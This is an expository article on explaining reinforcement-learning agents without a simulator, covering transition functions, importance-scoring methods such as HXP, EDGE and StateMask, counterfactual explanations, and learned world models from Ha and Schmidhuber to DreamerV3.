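# Using learned world models to explain reinforcement-learning agents without a simulator

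## Reinforcement-learning agents, simulators and the transition function

Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents understandable to people. These agents are AI systems that learn by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, such as when to change lanes on a motorway or where to drop a token in a board game. What they learn is usually stored in a neural network, and people can't understand it by reading the network's numbers. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers that propose ways to address this problem.

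Many of these remedies rely on claims about things that did not happen. For example, saying that an agent succeeded because it picked up a key roughly means that it would have done worse without the key. Checking this requires knowing how the environment would have responded. Researchers usually find out by using a simulator, a program that implements the environment and that they can run forward from a chosen state. A smaller line of work tries to avoid using a simulator by learning the environment's responses from recorded experience.

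### An agent, a key and a door

A small grid is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In the one that Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, used, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. At each step it chooses one of five actions: go straight, turn left, turn right, take the key from the square ahead, or open or close the door. Five facts describe the situation completely, namely the agent's column, its row, the direction it faces, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Such a description is a state. (A robot in a house rarely has the whole state. It has an observation, which is whatever part of the state its sensors pick up.)

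After every action, the environment gives the agent a number called the reward. In this grid, the reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal. It is then at most 1, and lower the longer the agent took. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is its total reward over the whole run.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can be deterministic, giving one action per state, π(s) = a, or stochastic, giving each action a probability, π(a|s).

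The transition function, p(s'|s,a), gives the probability that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent faces the closed door with the key in hand and takes the door action, p is 1 for the state in which the door is open and nothing else has changed, and 0 for every other state. If the agent lacks the key, the same action leaves the state unchanged with probability 1. In many environments, an action can lead to more than one state. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) includes a frozen lake among its environments, where an agent that chooses a direction moves that way with probability 0.6 and slides to either side with probability 0.2 each.

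One can write out the transition function in full for a toy problem, but not for a kitchen. A five-by-five grid with four directions, a key and a door has at most 25 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 400 states, so with five actions the transition table has at most 2,000 rows.

The policy and transition function together produce a sequence of states and actions called a rollout. The policy picks an action, the transition function determines the probability of each next state, the policy picks again, and so on. An explainer (the person or program that produces the explanation) with a copy of the agent's network can easily use it to find the agent's action in any state. Predicting the next state is harder because it depends on the transition function, which the network doesn't provide.

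One more quantity looks as if it might help. The value function Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards after each successive action, E is the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose reaching the goal gives a fixed reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. If the goal is three steps straight ahead, Q(s, go straight) is 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that turns left first has to turn back, which adds two actions, so Q(s, turn left) is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent prefers to go straight because turning left first lowers the value by about 0.15.

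A Q-value of 0.81 predicts how much reward will follow an action, but not whether the agent will pick up a key or open a door. The usual way of learning Q-values doesn't produce a transition function either. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent takes an action, observes the reward r and the next state s', and shifts its estimate of Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s',a'), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in s'. It needs s' only for this update and can then discard it. Agents of this type are called model-free, and they can act well throughout the grid without a usable record of which state follows which. Model-based agents do learn and use an approximation of the transition function, but someone explaining a model-free agent has to look outside the agent to find out what would have followed a different action.

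### What a simulator gives the explainer

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a DeepMind technical report by Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), describes how an analyst with a simulator can put a trained agent into a test environment, reset the initial state, run the interaction forwards or backwards, change the seed of the random-number generator, and start a new branch of events from any point.

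*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses these operations in a method called COViz, which it applies to an agent that drives a car on a simulated motorway. At each state of a run, the program finds the action that the agent ranks second, forces the agent to take it, and lets the policy continue for seven steps. It stores the result, reloads the state where the branch began, and continues with the agent's preferred action. The program does this for 200 simulated runs. Viewers then see both outcomes in one picture, such as the car changing lanes and the car staying in its lane. The method depends on reloading earlier states, which is impossible on a real motorway.

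Comparing runs of an agent without intervening can give the wrong answer about what its success depends on. Déletang and colleagues show this with a key-and-door grid where the door is sometimes open from the start. One of their agents took the key almost every time the door was closed, and about half the time when it was open. In the runs they only observed, this agent collected the reward in 97.4% of cases with the key and in 98.9% without it, as if the key were useless. But the agent had gone without the key almost only when it did not need one, so observing more runs would have given the same wrong answer with greater confidence. When the researchers intervened so that the agent had no key, whatever the state of the door, success fell to 49.7%.

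A simulator also makes it easy to repeat a trial many times. On the frozen lake, an agent forced to step right slides somewhere else four times in ten, so a single trial gives very little evidence about the action. If the true success rate is one half, 100 trials give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 1,000 trials reduce it to about 1.6. Déletang and colleagues ran 1,000 rollouts in several of their experiments, which takes only moments in a grid.

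### Why the simulator is often missing

These operations are hard to perform outside the laboratory. Sakai and colleagues imagine a user who tells a domestic robot to wash a shirt, but the robot takes the shirt back out of the machine unwashed. To test what would have happened if the robot had left the shirt in the machine, someone would have to put the shirt back as dirty and dry as it was, return the robot to its place, and repeat this for every further trial.

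According to *AutoEval* (2025), a person conventionally has to be present throughout a robot's evaluation to supervise it, reset the scene between trials and score the result. *AutoEval* partly replaces that person with a second policy, trained to undo what the policy being tested did. This saves work, but it returns the scene to one of the usual starting positions. An explainer typically needs to return to the middle of a run, such as the moment when the robot's hand was on a shirt, and a reset policy of this kind does not recreate that state.

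A treatment policy learned from hospital records is even harder to explain. If the policy recommends a dose every few hours based on a patient's measurements, a doctor may ask what a lower dose would have done. No one can return the patient to their earlier condition to find out, and it would be indefensible to give new patients doses that the policy rates as inferior just to illustrate an explanation. Unless someone has a trustworthy simulation of the illness, the explainer has only the records, which show what doctors gave each patient and what followed, but not what would have happened with a different dose.

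Sometimes a simulator exists but the analyst may not use it freely, which Déletang and colleagues note can happen with proprietary technology. They also tested an extreme case, in which the analyst has one recorded run of an agent of unknown origin. The agent walks through an open gate into a room with a red and a green reward and takes the red one. The analyst wants to know whether it would have taken red in the other, identical room if that room's gate had been open. Déletang and colleagues trained two reference agents, one to collect red and one to collect green, gave both equal prior odds, and computed a probability of 0.992 that the unknown agent would have taken red again. This result depends on the assumption that the unknown agent is one of these two types, and they concede that such counterfactuals make no empirically verifiable claims. Their analyst lacks both the policy and the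 simulator, and learning how the environment responds would make up only for the missing simulator.

A simulator may also exist and run well but misrepresent the real environment. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that classical simulation often struggles to match reality when scenes are visually complex, when there is a lot of contact between objects, or when objects change shape. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, report that hand-built simulations often fail to reflect real conditions, so scores in simulation correlate poorly with results in the world. Both works are about evaluating robots rather than explaining them, but the same problem affects explanations, because an explanation computed in a simulator describes what happens in the simulator. If the simulated door always opens but the real one jams one time in three, the explanation will give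 the door little importance, even though it decides the outcome of many real runs.

### Four things a user may be asking

An explainer needs different information from the environment depending on the question. A 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, cited in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), found that people most want answers to "why?" and "why not?". The preliminary study for *Why?* (2021), a work on visual explanations, led to nearly the same two questions. But "why?" can express at least four different requests.

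Saulières and colleagues ask which actions in a recorded run were important for reaching a given outcome under the agent's policy. In the key-door grid, most actions just move the agent, and it can correct a wrong turn two actions later. Taking the key matters more because the agent can't get through the locked door without it. Few studies explain single runs. In his survey, Saulières counted 13 works that explain a particular sequence of events, compared with 90 that explain a single action and 176 that explain a policy as a whole.

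A user who asks why an agent did something may want to know what will happen next. In Sakai's story, a user asks a robot why it removed a shirt, and the robot replies that the shirt was in the washing machine. The answer is true but unhelpful, because the user wanted to hear the robot's plan, which was to soak the shirt in warm water first so that the dirt would be easier to remove.

A third question is why the agent did not do something else. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) answers it by comparing the expected consequences of a fact, what happened, with those of a foil, what the user had in mind. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) lets users name the foil themselves and compares outcomes over two seconds. According to Amitai and colleagues, seeing two futures answers "what if?", but the viewer still has to infer the agent's preferences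 from them. They consider the agent's own Q-values, broken down by type of reward, a more direct answer to "why?". In their two user studies, participants who got both the comparison and the Q-values understood the agents' preferences better than participants who got only one.

Finally, a user may ask what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise. Answering this question means keeping the user's preferred action fixed and changing the state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who does not realise that the colour of a pallet matters to the agent. Showing this user what would have followed their preferred action does not explain why the agent chose differently. Telling them that the agent would have taken that action with a pallet of another colour is more useful, especially if they cannot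 retrain the agent but can swap the pallet. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found few methods for answering this kind of question, and the first of them needed access to the agent's internal parameters.

Researchers call answers to both of the last two requests counterfactuals. In the broad sense, a counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if the action or the state had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

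### Learning the transition function instead

Each step in a log of the agent's behavior consists of a state, an action and the next state, and each such triple is one sample from the transition function p(s'|s,a). Given enough of these triples, a neural network can learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. The trained network is called a world model, a term that Sakai and colleagues take from earlier work by Ha and Schmidhuber. World models often also predict rewards and the end of the episode.

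The proposal is to run the explainer's queries on a learned world model instead of a simulator. Sakai and colleagues have their agent learn such a model so that it can estimate what follows an action without carrying the action out. Saulières and colleagues assume a known transition function in their method. They call this a strong assumption and say that an approximation learned by a model-based method could replace the function during explanation. In the key-door grid, the explainer would use the model to simulate the agent in front of the closed door without the key, let the policy run, record what happens, and repeat this a thousand times, all without acting in the real environment.

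In a somewhat encouraging result from robot testing, Quevedo and colleagues found that a learned model preserved the relative ranking of different policies, although it had difficulty simulating realistic interaction with objects. Explaining an agent is harder than ranking policies because it requires predicting the results of actions the agent rarely takes. For example, the log of a competent agent contains very few attempts to open the door without the key.

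## Why importance scores and simulated futures need a transition model

Some explanations of an agent don't require predicting how the environment would respond. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice of action, and a program can draw one by altering the image and querying the policy again. A decision tree that imitates the policy presents its choices as readable rules, and fitting one requires only recorded pairs of states and actions. Saulières's survey lists 34 works that build a readable imitation of a policy, half of them as decision trees. These explanations show what the agent responds to, but not whether its actions affected what happened later.

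Methods for explaining the later effects of an action differ in what they require. A few use the agent's own value estimates or recordings of past runs. Others need an environment that the explainer can run or reset to an earlier state, and the most demanding need the probability of every possible next state. Methods that require less can generally be used to answer fewer questions.

### Importance from the agent's own value estimates

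A simple importance score compares the agent's best and worst options in a state:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), over all actions a

Torrey and Taylor used this gap in 2013 to decide when a teaching agent with a limited supply of advice should help a learning agent. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, uses it to choose the moments for a short summary of an agent's behaviour. In the key-door grid, three steps from the goal, the gap is about 0.15, because the agent's worst action is a turn that it then has to reverse. If one of the actions dropped the agent into a pit that ended the run without reward, that action's Q-value would be 0 and the gap would be 0.81.

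Computing the gap between Q-values doesn't require a transition function, because training has already averaged over the environment's responses. But training does this only for the return, so a user can't use Q-values trained on reaching a goal to find which action was important for keeping a drone in its own part of a map.

The gap also depends heavily on the worst action. A state with one disastrous action out of five can get the same score as a state with four. A trained agent seldom takes its worst action, so training rarely corrects that action's Q-value. LazyMDP, a related method, subtracts the average Q-value instead of the lowest, which gives the two states different scores. Neither score can be computed for an agent without a Q-function, and some training methods adjust the policy without learning one.

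*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) raises another problem. Value functions are meant to help an agent learn, and they tend to give similar values to consecutive states, so no step stands out much. In the video game Pong, the researchers attacked an agent at 10% of its time steps, using different importance scores to select them. The agent's winning rate fell by 36 percentage points with LazyMDP, 0.4 points with a ranking by state value, and 85 points with their own method, StateMask. They cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for the state-value ranking, but HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap between action values, so the ranking's poor result is weak evidence against it.

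### Importance from recorded runs

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the final reward of each run from its recorded states and actions. It does not use the agent's values or even its policy.

A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, turns the state and action at each step into a vector, and a smaller network summarises the whole run in another vector. From these, a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs, computes a number f for each time step. It takes account of similarities between time steps and between whole runs. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

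y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

Guo and colleagues treat the weight of a step as its importance. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every run, so they show which time steps matter in general. To explain a particular run, they either add the steps that correlate strongly with the generally important ones or train a small network to compute separate weights for each run. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) takes a similar approach, using a method that learns to predict the return from a video of a run, then masks parts of the input to find the states the prediction depends on.

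Methods of this kind find what correlates with reward in the recordings, which may not be what causes it. In the key-and-door experiment by Déletang and colleagues, for example, intervening showed that taking the key was important, but a model trained to predict reward from the observed runs would probably have assigned it little importance.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that EDGE performs poorly on long runs. They found StateMask clearly better than EDGE in the strategy game StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu. EDGE is also limited to explaining the reward. One could train a similar model to predict another outcome, such as whether the agent picked up the key, but it would still learn from correlations.

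### The probability that an action made a difference

*Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2023) presents History eXplanation via Predicates (HXP), a method that lets the user choose the outcome. The user expresses it as a predicate, d, which can be any condition that is either true or false in a given state, such as "the agent is in a hole" or "every drone is in a different region". HXP then scores each action in a history, or recorded run, by how much more likely it made d than the other available actions would have.

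To score an action a that the agent took in state s, the program does the following:

1. It lists every state that can follow a in s, with its probability p(s'|s,a).
2. From each of these states it lets the policy choose the next action, lists the states that can follow, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. It repeats this for k steps.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the final states in which d is true. This sum is the utility of the action, u(s,a).
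4. It computes the utility of every other action available in s in the same way, and subtracts their average from u(s,a).

The importance score is therefore

imp(s,a) = u(s,a) − average of u(s,a') over the other actions a'

Suppose the predicate comes true with probability 0.9 after the agent's action, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 after the two alternatives. The alternatives average 0.45, so the score is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. If the agent had taken the action with probability 0.3 instead, the other two would average 0.75 and the score would be 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45. Scores range from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that the predicate always comes true after the agent's action and never after any other.

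The score measures the chosen action's advantage over an alternative picked at random, which can be much larger than its advantage over the next-best action. If the alternatives had probabilities of 0.9 and 0, the score would again be 0.45, even though one of them is as good as the chosen action.

Saulières and colleagues analysed a run on the slippery frozen lake in which the agent at one point chooses to go left when there is a hole directly to its left. Going left leads into the hole with probability 0.6, going up or down with probability 0.2 each, and going right with probability 0. Over this single step, the score of "left" for the predicate "the agent is in a hole" is 0.6 − (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.47. Over the full horizon, the exact score was 0.315, which is lower because the agent can also slip into a hole later, whichever action it takes first. The other four actions in the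 run had negative scores, so they made a fall less likely than the alternatives would have. The method therefore identified going left as dangerous even though the agent actually slid sideways and missed the hole.

The program needs the transition function in step 1 for every available action, and in step 2 for every state it reaches. With three outcomes per action, the number of paths grows from 3⁵ = 243 after five steps to about 3.5 billion after twenty. Merging paths that arrive at the same square keeps the number manageable in a small grid, but not in problems with very many states.

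Saulières and colleagues prove that computing the score is #W[1]-hard when k is the parameter, which means that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Their proof starts from the problem of counting cliques in a network of n points, some of them joined by lines. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. An agent colours the point it stands on red, and the environment moves it to a random point that is not yet red. The predicate is that the red points form a clique. Every set of points of a given size is equally likely to be coloured, so the probability of the predicate is the number of cliques of that size divided by the number of possible sets. A fast way to compute the utility would therefore also be a fast way to count cliques. Computer scientists believe that any method of counting them takes time that grows as n raised to a power that increases with k, so each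 additional step can multiply the computing time.

The researchers therefore also offer an approximation that follows every branch for the first few steps and only the most likely transition after that. For single drones in a windy grid, on runs of five actions, following a single branch for the last four steps reduced the average computing time from 28 seconds to 0.8. Across the different settings, the approximation chose the same most important action as the full calculation in 76% of the runs of Connect 4, a game in which players drop tokens into columns to line up four, and in 87% to 89% of the runs in the other problems. Both calculations use the same transition function, so if it is wrong, both can be wrong in the same way and still agree.

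HXP needs the transition function when it generates explanations, though not while the agent trains. For the lake and the wind, the problem definitions supplied the probabilities. In Connect 4, the environment's response is the opponent's move, and the HXP paper notes that the transition function of an average player is unknown. Even this small test problem therefore needed a learned substitute, which was the most likely move from a second trained agent's policy.

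### Working backwards through a long run

For longer runs, Saulières and colleagues developed a backward variant, B-HXP, which looks only a few steps ahead at a time. In their example, a man called Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads. The user wants to know why Bob isn't hungry at the end. Eating was the most important of the last four actions. Just before eating, Bob was hungry and had a full fridge, which was enough to make eating effective. B-HXP then uses "Bob is hungry and the fridge is full" as its new predicate and examines the four actions before the meal, of which shopping is the most important. The explanation is that Bob went shopping and then ate.

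To find the new predicate, the program takes the state in which the important action happened and tests which of that state's features can be dropped. It keeps some features fixed and varies the others. If a large enough share of the resulting states have a utility at least as high as the original state's, the program can drop the varied features. The user sets the required share, which was 100% in Bob's case and 70% in an example on the frozen lake.

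The short horizon limits the number of paths to consider. On the lake, looking four steps ahead produces at most 81 paths per action, compared with 531,441 for a run of twelve actions. Finding the new predicates is still a hard counting problem because the number of states to check can be huge. The researchers therefore checked only ten sampled states for each feature, which let them explain a twelve-action lake run in 2 seconds and a Connect 4 game in 10 seconds.

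In the Connect 4 game, three of the four actions that B-HXP selected helped to set up the winning diagonal. But the new predicates soon became very narrow, and the second one specified the entire board. No action makes one exact board likely, so the earliest actions scored 0.003 or less. The researchers also warn that the causal link weakens, since each round finds only a possible cause of a possible cause.

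The backward variant also needs the transition function to cover states that the run never visited. The program varies the features of a state and has to compute how well the policy would do in the resulting states. A recording of the run contains no evidence about what follows them.

### Replacing the agent's actions with random ones

StateMask does without transition probabilities, but it needs an environment in which the agent can act. Cheng and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train a second network, the mask, to interfere with it. In each state the mask outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's own action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random different action replaces it. The training objective is to minimise

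|η(agent with mask) − η(agent alone)|

where η is the expected total reward. A mask that never interfered would satisfy this objective perfectly, so the training also favours masks that interfere more often. If the trained mask usually leaves the agent alone in a state, that state is important. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball flies towards its opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle.

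In each round of training, the masked agent acts in the environment and the mask learns from the rewards. The method doesn't need an explicit p(s'|s,a), but it does need a steady supply of new transitions, many of them following random actions. Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can overlook important states if a helpful one and a harmful one in the same run cancel out.

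They also acknowledge that random actions may be unacceptable where safety is critical. They argue that developers usually have to build a simulator to train an agent for such a setting, and that the explainer can use it too. They leave cases without a simulator to future work. Their argument therefore doesn't help with a treatment policy learned from hospital records if nobody has built a simulator for it.

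Later methods still require running each agent in the environment with altered actions. *RICE* (2024), which uses explanations to improve an agent's training, adopts the StateMask rule for replacing actions. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the rule to several agents that share information about their masked states.

### Why testing an importance score takes a simulator

A method can compute importance scores from recordings without a simulator, but the usual test of those scores needs one. Guo and colleagues introduced the test with EDGE, and Cheng and colleagues used it to compare StateMask with its rivals. The test ranks the time steps of a recorded run by importance, then finds the continuous stretch (covering 10% of the run, for example) that contains the most high-ranking steps. It fast-forwards the agent to the start of that stretch, forces it to act at random throughout it, and then lets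 the policy finish the run. The more the final reward changes, the higher the explanation's fidelity, meaning how well it identifies the steps on which the reward depended.

The test requires the explainer to return to the middle of a run, see what follows actions the agent did not choose, and continue to the end. Recordings of a competent Pong agent won't show what happens when its paddle moves at random just as the ball arrives.

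Cheng and colleagues tested 500 runs per agent and found that StateMask had the highest fidelity in every game. The comparison somewhat favours StateMask because it learns by replacing actions with random ones, and the test does the same. They also showed 41 people videos with highlighted steps and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of these people, 71% chose StateMask for a nearly optimal agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one. This result doesn't depend on random actions, but an explanation can match people's intuition without identifying what the agent's success depended on.

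### Comparing the agent's future with the user's alternative

Importance scores reduce possible futures to a number. Other methods show the futures themselves, and they use the transition function even more directly.

In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa and colleagues describe an agent that crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why the agent moves up and then right instead of moving right until it reaches a wall and then up. To answer, the program has to turn the suggested route into a policy it can compare with the agent's own.

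It does this by giving extra reward to the user's preferred actions and learning a value function Q_I from that reward. Adding this function to the agent's own Q-values produces the values of the alternative policy:

Q_f(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

The extra reward fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative policy follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. Forcing the suggested actions instead would not show how this agent would carry on afterwards. The program first calls the transition function when it learns Q_I by simulation.

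The program then produces the two futures. Starting from the current state, it looks up the agent's action, calls the transition function to get the next state, and repeats this for n steps. It does the same with the alternative policy. If an action can have several outcomes, the program can keep the most probable one at each step, or build a chain that includes the others with their probabilities.

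The result is two lists of states, which may mean little to the user. Classifiers trained to recognise situations such as "next to a trap" translate the lists into words. The program then reports only the consequences that the two futures don't share, such as the agent ending up beside the monster on the user's route.

Van der Waa and colleagues note that a separate machine-learning model can learn the transition function if no explicit one is available, and their diagram of the method includes such a model. The idea of computing explanations in a learned model therefore dates back to at least 2018. Their pilot study did not test whether such a model predicts the consequences correctly. The 82 participants compared prepared example explanations and preferred those that covered the agent's overall policy and gave ample information. The model's accuracy matters particularly for the user's route,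 because that route may lead through states that the agent normally avoids.

### Likely, favourable and unfavourable futures

A user may also want to know what to expect without suggesting an alternative. *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, 2023) presents Scenario-Explanation, a method that shows the user three futures: a likely one, one in which the environment favours the agent, and one in which it works against the agent.

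To generate the likely future, the program applies the policy's action at each step and uses the transition function to find the most probable next state. The result can mislead a user who takes it as a forecast. If each action has its intended effect with probability 0.6, the probability that five consecutive actions all do is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. On the frozen lake in this experiment, the agent moved in each of three directions with probability 1/3, so many futures were equally likely and the program showed one of them.

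Saulières and colleagues prove, with another argument about cliques, that finding the best and worst futures exactly is again too hard in general. They approximate these futures by treating the environment as a second agent. They train one policy for a favourable environment, which receives the same reward as the agent, and one for a hostile environment, which receives roughly the opposite. On the lake, the hostile policy receives 1 when the agent falls into a hole and −1 when the agent reaches the goal. Given the agent's state and chosen action, each policy selects one of the possible next states.

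Training these policies requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how probable each one is. After the agent chooses "down", for example, the hostile policy may move it down, left or right, but not up. The program must also be able to make the selected outcome happen. A simulator allows this, but a program can't make the wind push a real drone into a tree. The two trained policies also aren't world models in the usual sense, because they choose the most helpful or harmful outcome they can find, however improbable, and don't estimate what usually happens.

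The researchers used the transition function again to check the results. For each starting state, they generated 10,000 random futures and calculated what share were no better than the favourable one and what share were no worse than the unfavourable one. These shares averaged 82% and 83% on an 8 × 8 lake, and 92% and 94% for the drones. The researchers attribute the lower figures on the lake to starting states in a part of the map that the agent had explored little during training. More generally, they warn that explanations will be worse for states the agent visits less often.

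On a separate 7 × 7 lake, where a good policy can avoid every hole, the hostile policy learned nothing. Saulières and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the agent's policy is safe. The evidence is strong only if the hostile policy would have found a way to make the agent fall if one existed. Poor training could also explain the result.

### How common the requirement is

There is no simple count of the methods that need a simulator or a transition function. Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, sorts methods by what they explain and how they present the explanation, not by what they must know about the environment. Methods in the same category can therefore need very different information. For example, EDGE and HXP both explain a run by its important steps, but EDGE needs only recordings, while HXP needs every transition probability.

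The table sorts the methods by these requirements.

| Method | What it needs from the agent | What it needs from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Q-values (HIGHLIGHTS) | Q-values | States to score |
| EDGE (Guo and colleagues) | Recorded actions | Recorded states and rewards |
| StateMask (Cheng and colleagues) | Its action in any state | New runs that include random actions |
| Fidelity test | Its action in any state | A return to the middle of a run, and new runs from there |
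| Expected consequences (van der Waa and colleagues) | Q-values | Next states for both the agent's and the user's actions |
| Scenario-Explanation (Saulières and colleagues) | Its action in any state | The most likely next state, and control over which possible one follows |
| HXP and its backward variant (Saulières and colleagues) | Its action in any state | Every possible next state and its probability |

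HXP requires less in practice than its definition suggests. The utility of an action is a probability, so a program can estimate it by running many rollouts and counting how often the predicate comes true. The program only needs to sample next states with the right frequencies, which a simulator or a suitable learned model can do. A model that always predicts a single next state can show one possible future, but if the policy is deterministic, it gives every utility as 0 or 1. For example, it would treat an action that leads into a hole six times in ten as certain to do so.

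## How a world model is learned and what an explainer needs from it

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks on recordings of two video games to sample what happens next. They aimed to train agents rather than explain them, but their design shows clearly how a learned transition function works. It separates three jobs that later designs partly merge: compressing what the agent sees, predicting what comes next, and choosing an action.

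### Three networks

The first network, V, compresses each frame of the game. A frame of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 12,288 numbers. V reduces them to a vector z, or code, with 32 numbers for a car-racing game and 64 for a scenario from the shooting game Doom. V is a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and a random draw from these gives z. The decoder then reconstructs the frame from z. Training brings the reconstruction closer to the original frame. It also keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, which makes the decoder more robust to somewhat unrealistic codes from the second network.

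That second network, M, makes the predictions. For Doom, it estimates

P(zₜ₊₁, doneₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action, doneₜ₊₁ is true if the agent dies in the next frame, and hₜ is M's memory, a vector M updates at every step. The code and the memory together replace the state s in p(s'|s,a). The memory matters because a single frame doesn't show which way a fireball is moving.

M predicts the next code as a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. This suits a game in which a monster either shoots or doesn't, because a different curve can represent each outcome, and the weights give their probabilities. A single curve would fit best somewhere between the two outcomes, at a half-formed fireball that the game never shows.

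Training takes three steps:

1. An agent that acts at random plays 10,000 episodes, and a program records every frame and action.
2. V learns to compress the recorded frames, and then turns each recording into a sequence of codes.
3. M works through these sequences. At each step it receives the recorded code and action, and it learns to give a high probability to what came next.

In step 3, M always receives a code from the recording. During a rollout it receives its own last prediction instead, so its errors can build up and the rollout can drift further from what the game would have done.

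The third network, the controller C, is the policy. It multiplies z and h by a table of weights to get the action. In Doom it has 1,088 parameters, compared with about 6.1 million in V and M together. Ha and Schmidhuber kept it small so they could train it by evolution, trying many variants and building on the best. In the racing game, where C trained in the real environment, it scored 906 points on average with both z and h as input, and 632 with z alone. Evidently h contains useful information about what is coming.

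### Training a controller inside the model

In the Doom scenario, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can only dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller, C, entirely inside M, without running the game, and then tested it in the real game. At each training step, C chose an action and M sampled the next code.

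They repeated this with different sampling temperatures, τ, which control how random M's predictions are. In the usual form of this technique, the program raises the weight of each curve to the power 1/τ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose M gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting. Sampling at τ = 1 leaves that probability unchanged. It falls to about 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1, and rises to about 13% at τ = 1.15.

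| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the end in the model but did slightly worse than a random policy in the real game. At τ = 0.1, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller could survive without learning to dodge.

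The controller could also exploit subtler errors in M. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some episodes and put out fireballs as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for this behaviour in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the paper. M is most often wrong in states unlike those in its recordings, and training steers the controller towards such states whenever the error raises its score. The controller also receives M's memory as input, which is like giving a player access to the game's internal variables. Extra randomness makes these tricks less reliable. The controller trained at τ = 1.15 did best in the real game. The one trained at τ = 1.30 scored lower on average, but it took fewer risks and its scores varied much less.

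Running a finished policy in a world model is safer than training one there, because the finished policy has not adapted to the model's errors. But some explanation methods train something new, such as StateMask's mask and Scenario-Explanation's hostile environment. If trained inside a learned model, both would exploit its errors, as the Doom controller did. For example, if the model's monsters never fire in some state, the mask will learn that random actions are harmless there and mark the state as unimportant.

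### What later designs changed

Recordings of random play were enough for these two games, but Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder environments to need repeated rounds of data collection, because an agent can reach many parts of them only after it has learned to act well. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train their agent DreamerV3 this way, with the agent continuing to act in the real environment while its world model learns from the growing record of its experience.

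DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent state-space model, which divides the state into a memory and a random code:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

The previous memory, code and action exactly determine the memory h. The code z is drawn at random and supplies what the past does not determine, such as whether a monster fires. When a real frame is available, an encoder computes z from the frame and the memory. Training brings the model's prediction of z and the encoder's output closer together, so that the model can later continue without frames. It does this partly by making the codes easier to predict, which could remove information from them. This part of the objective therefore has a tenth of the weight of the part that improves the prediction, and training switches off both parts once the prediction and the encoder's output are close enough.

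The model also uses h and z to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the frame. Its parts are all trained together, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber trained V first and then M.

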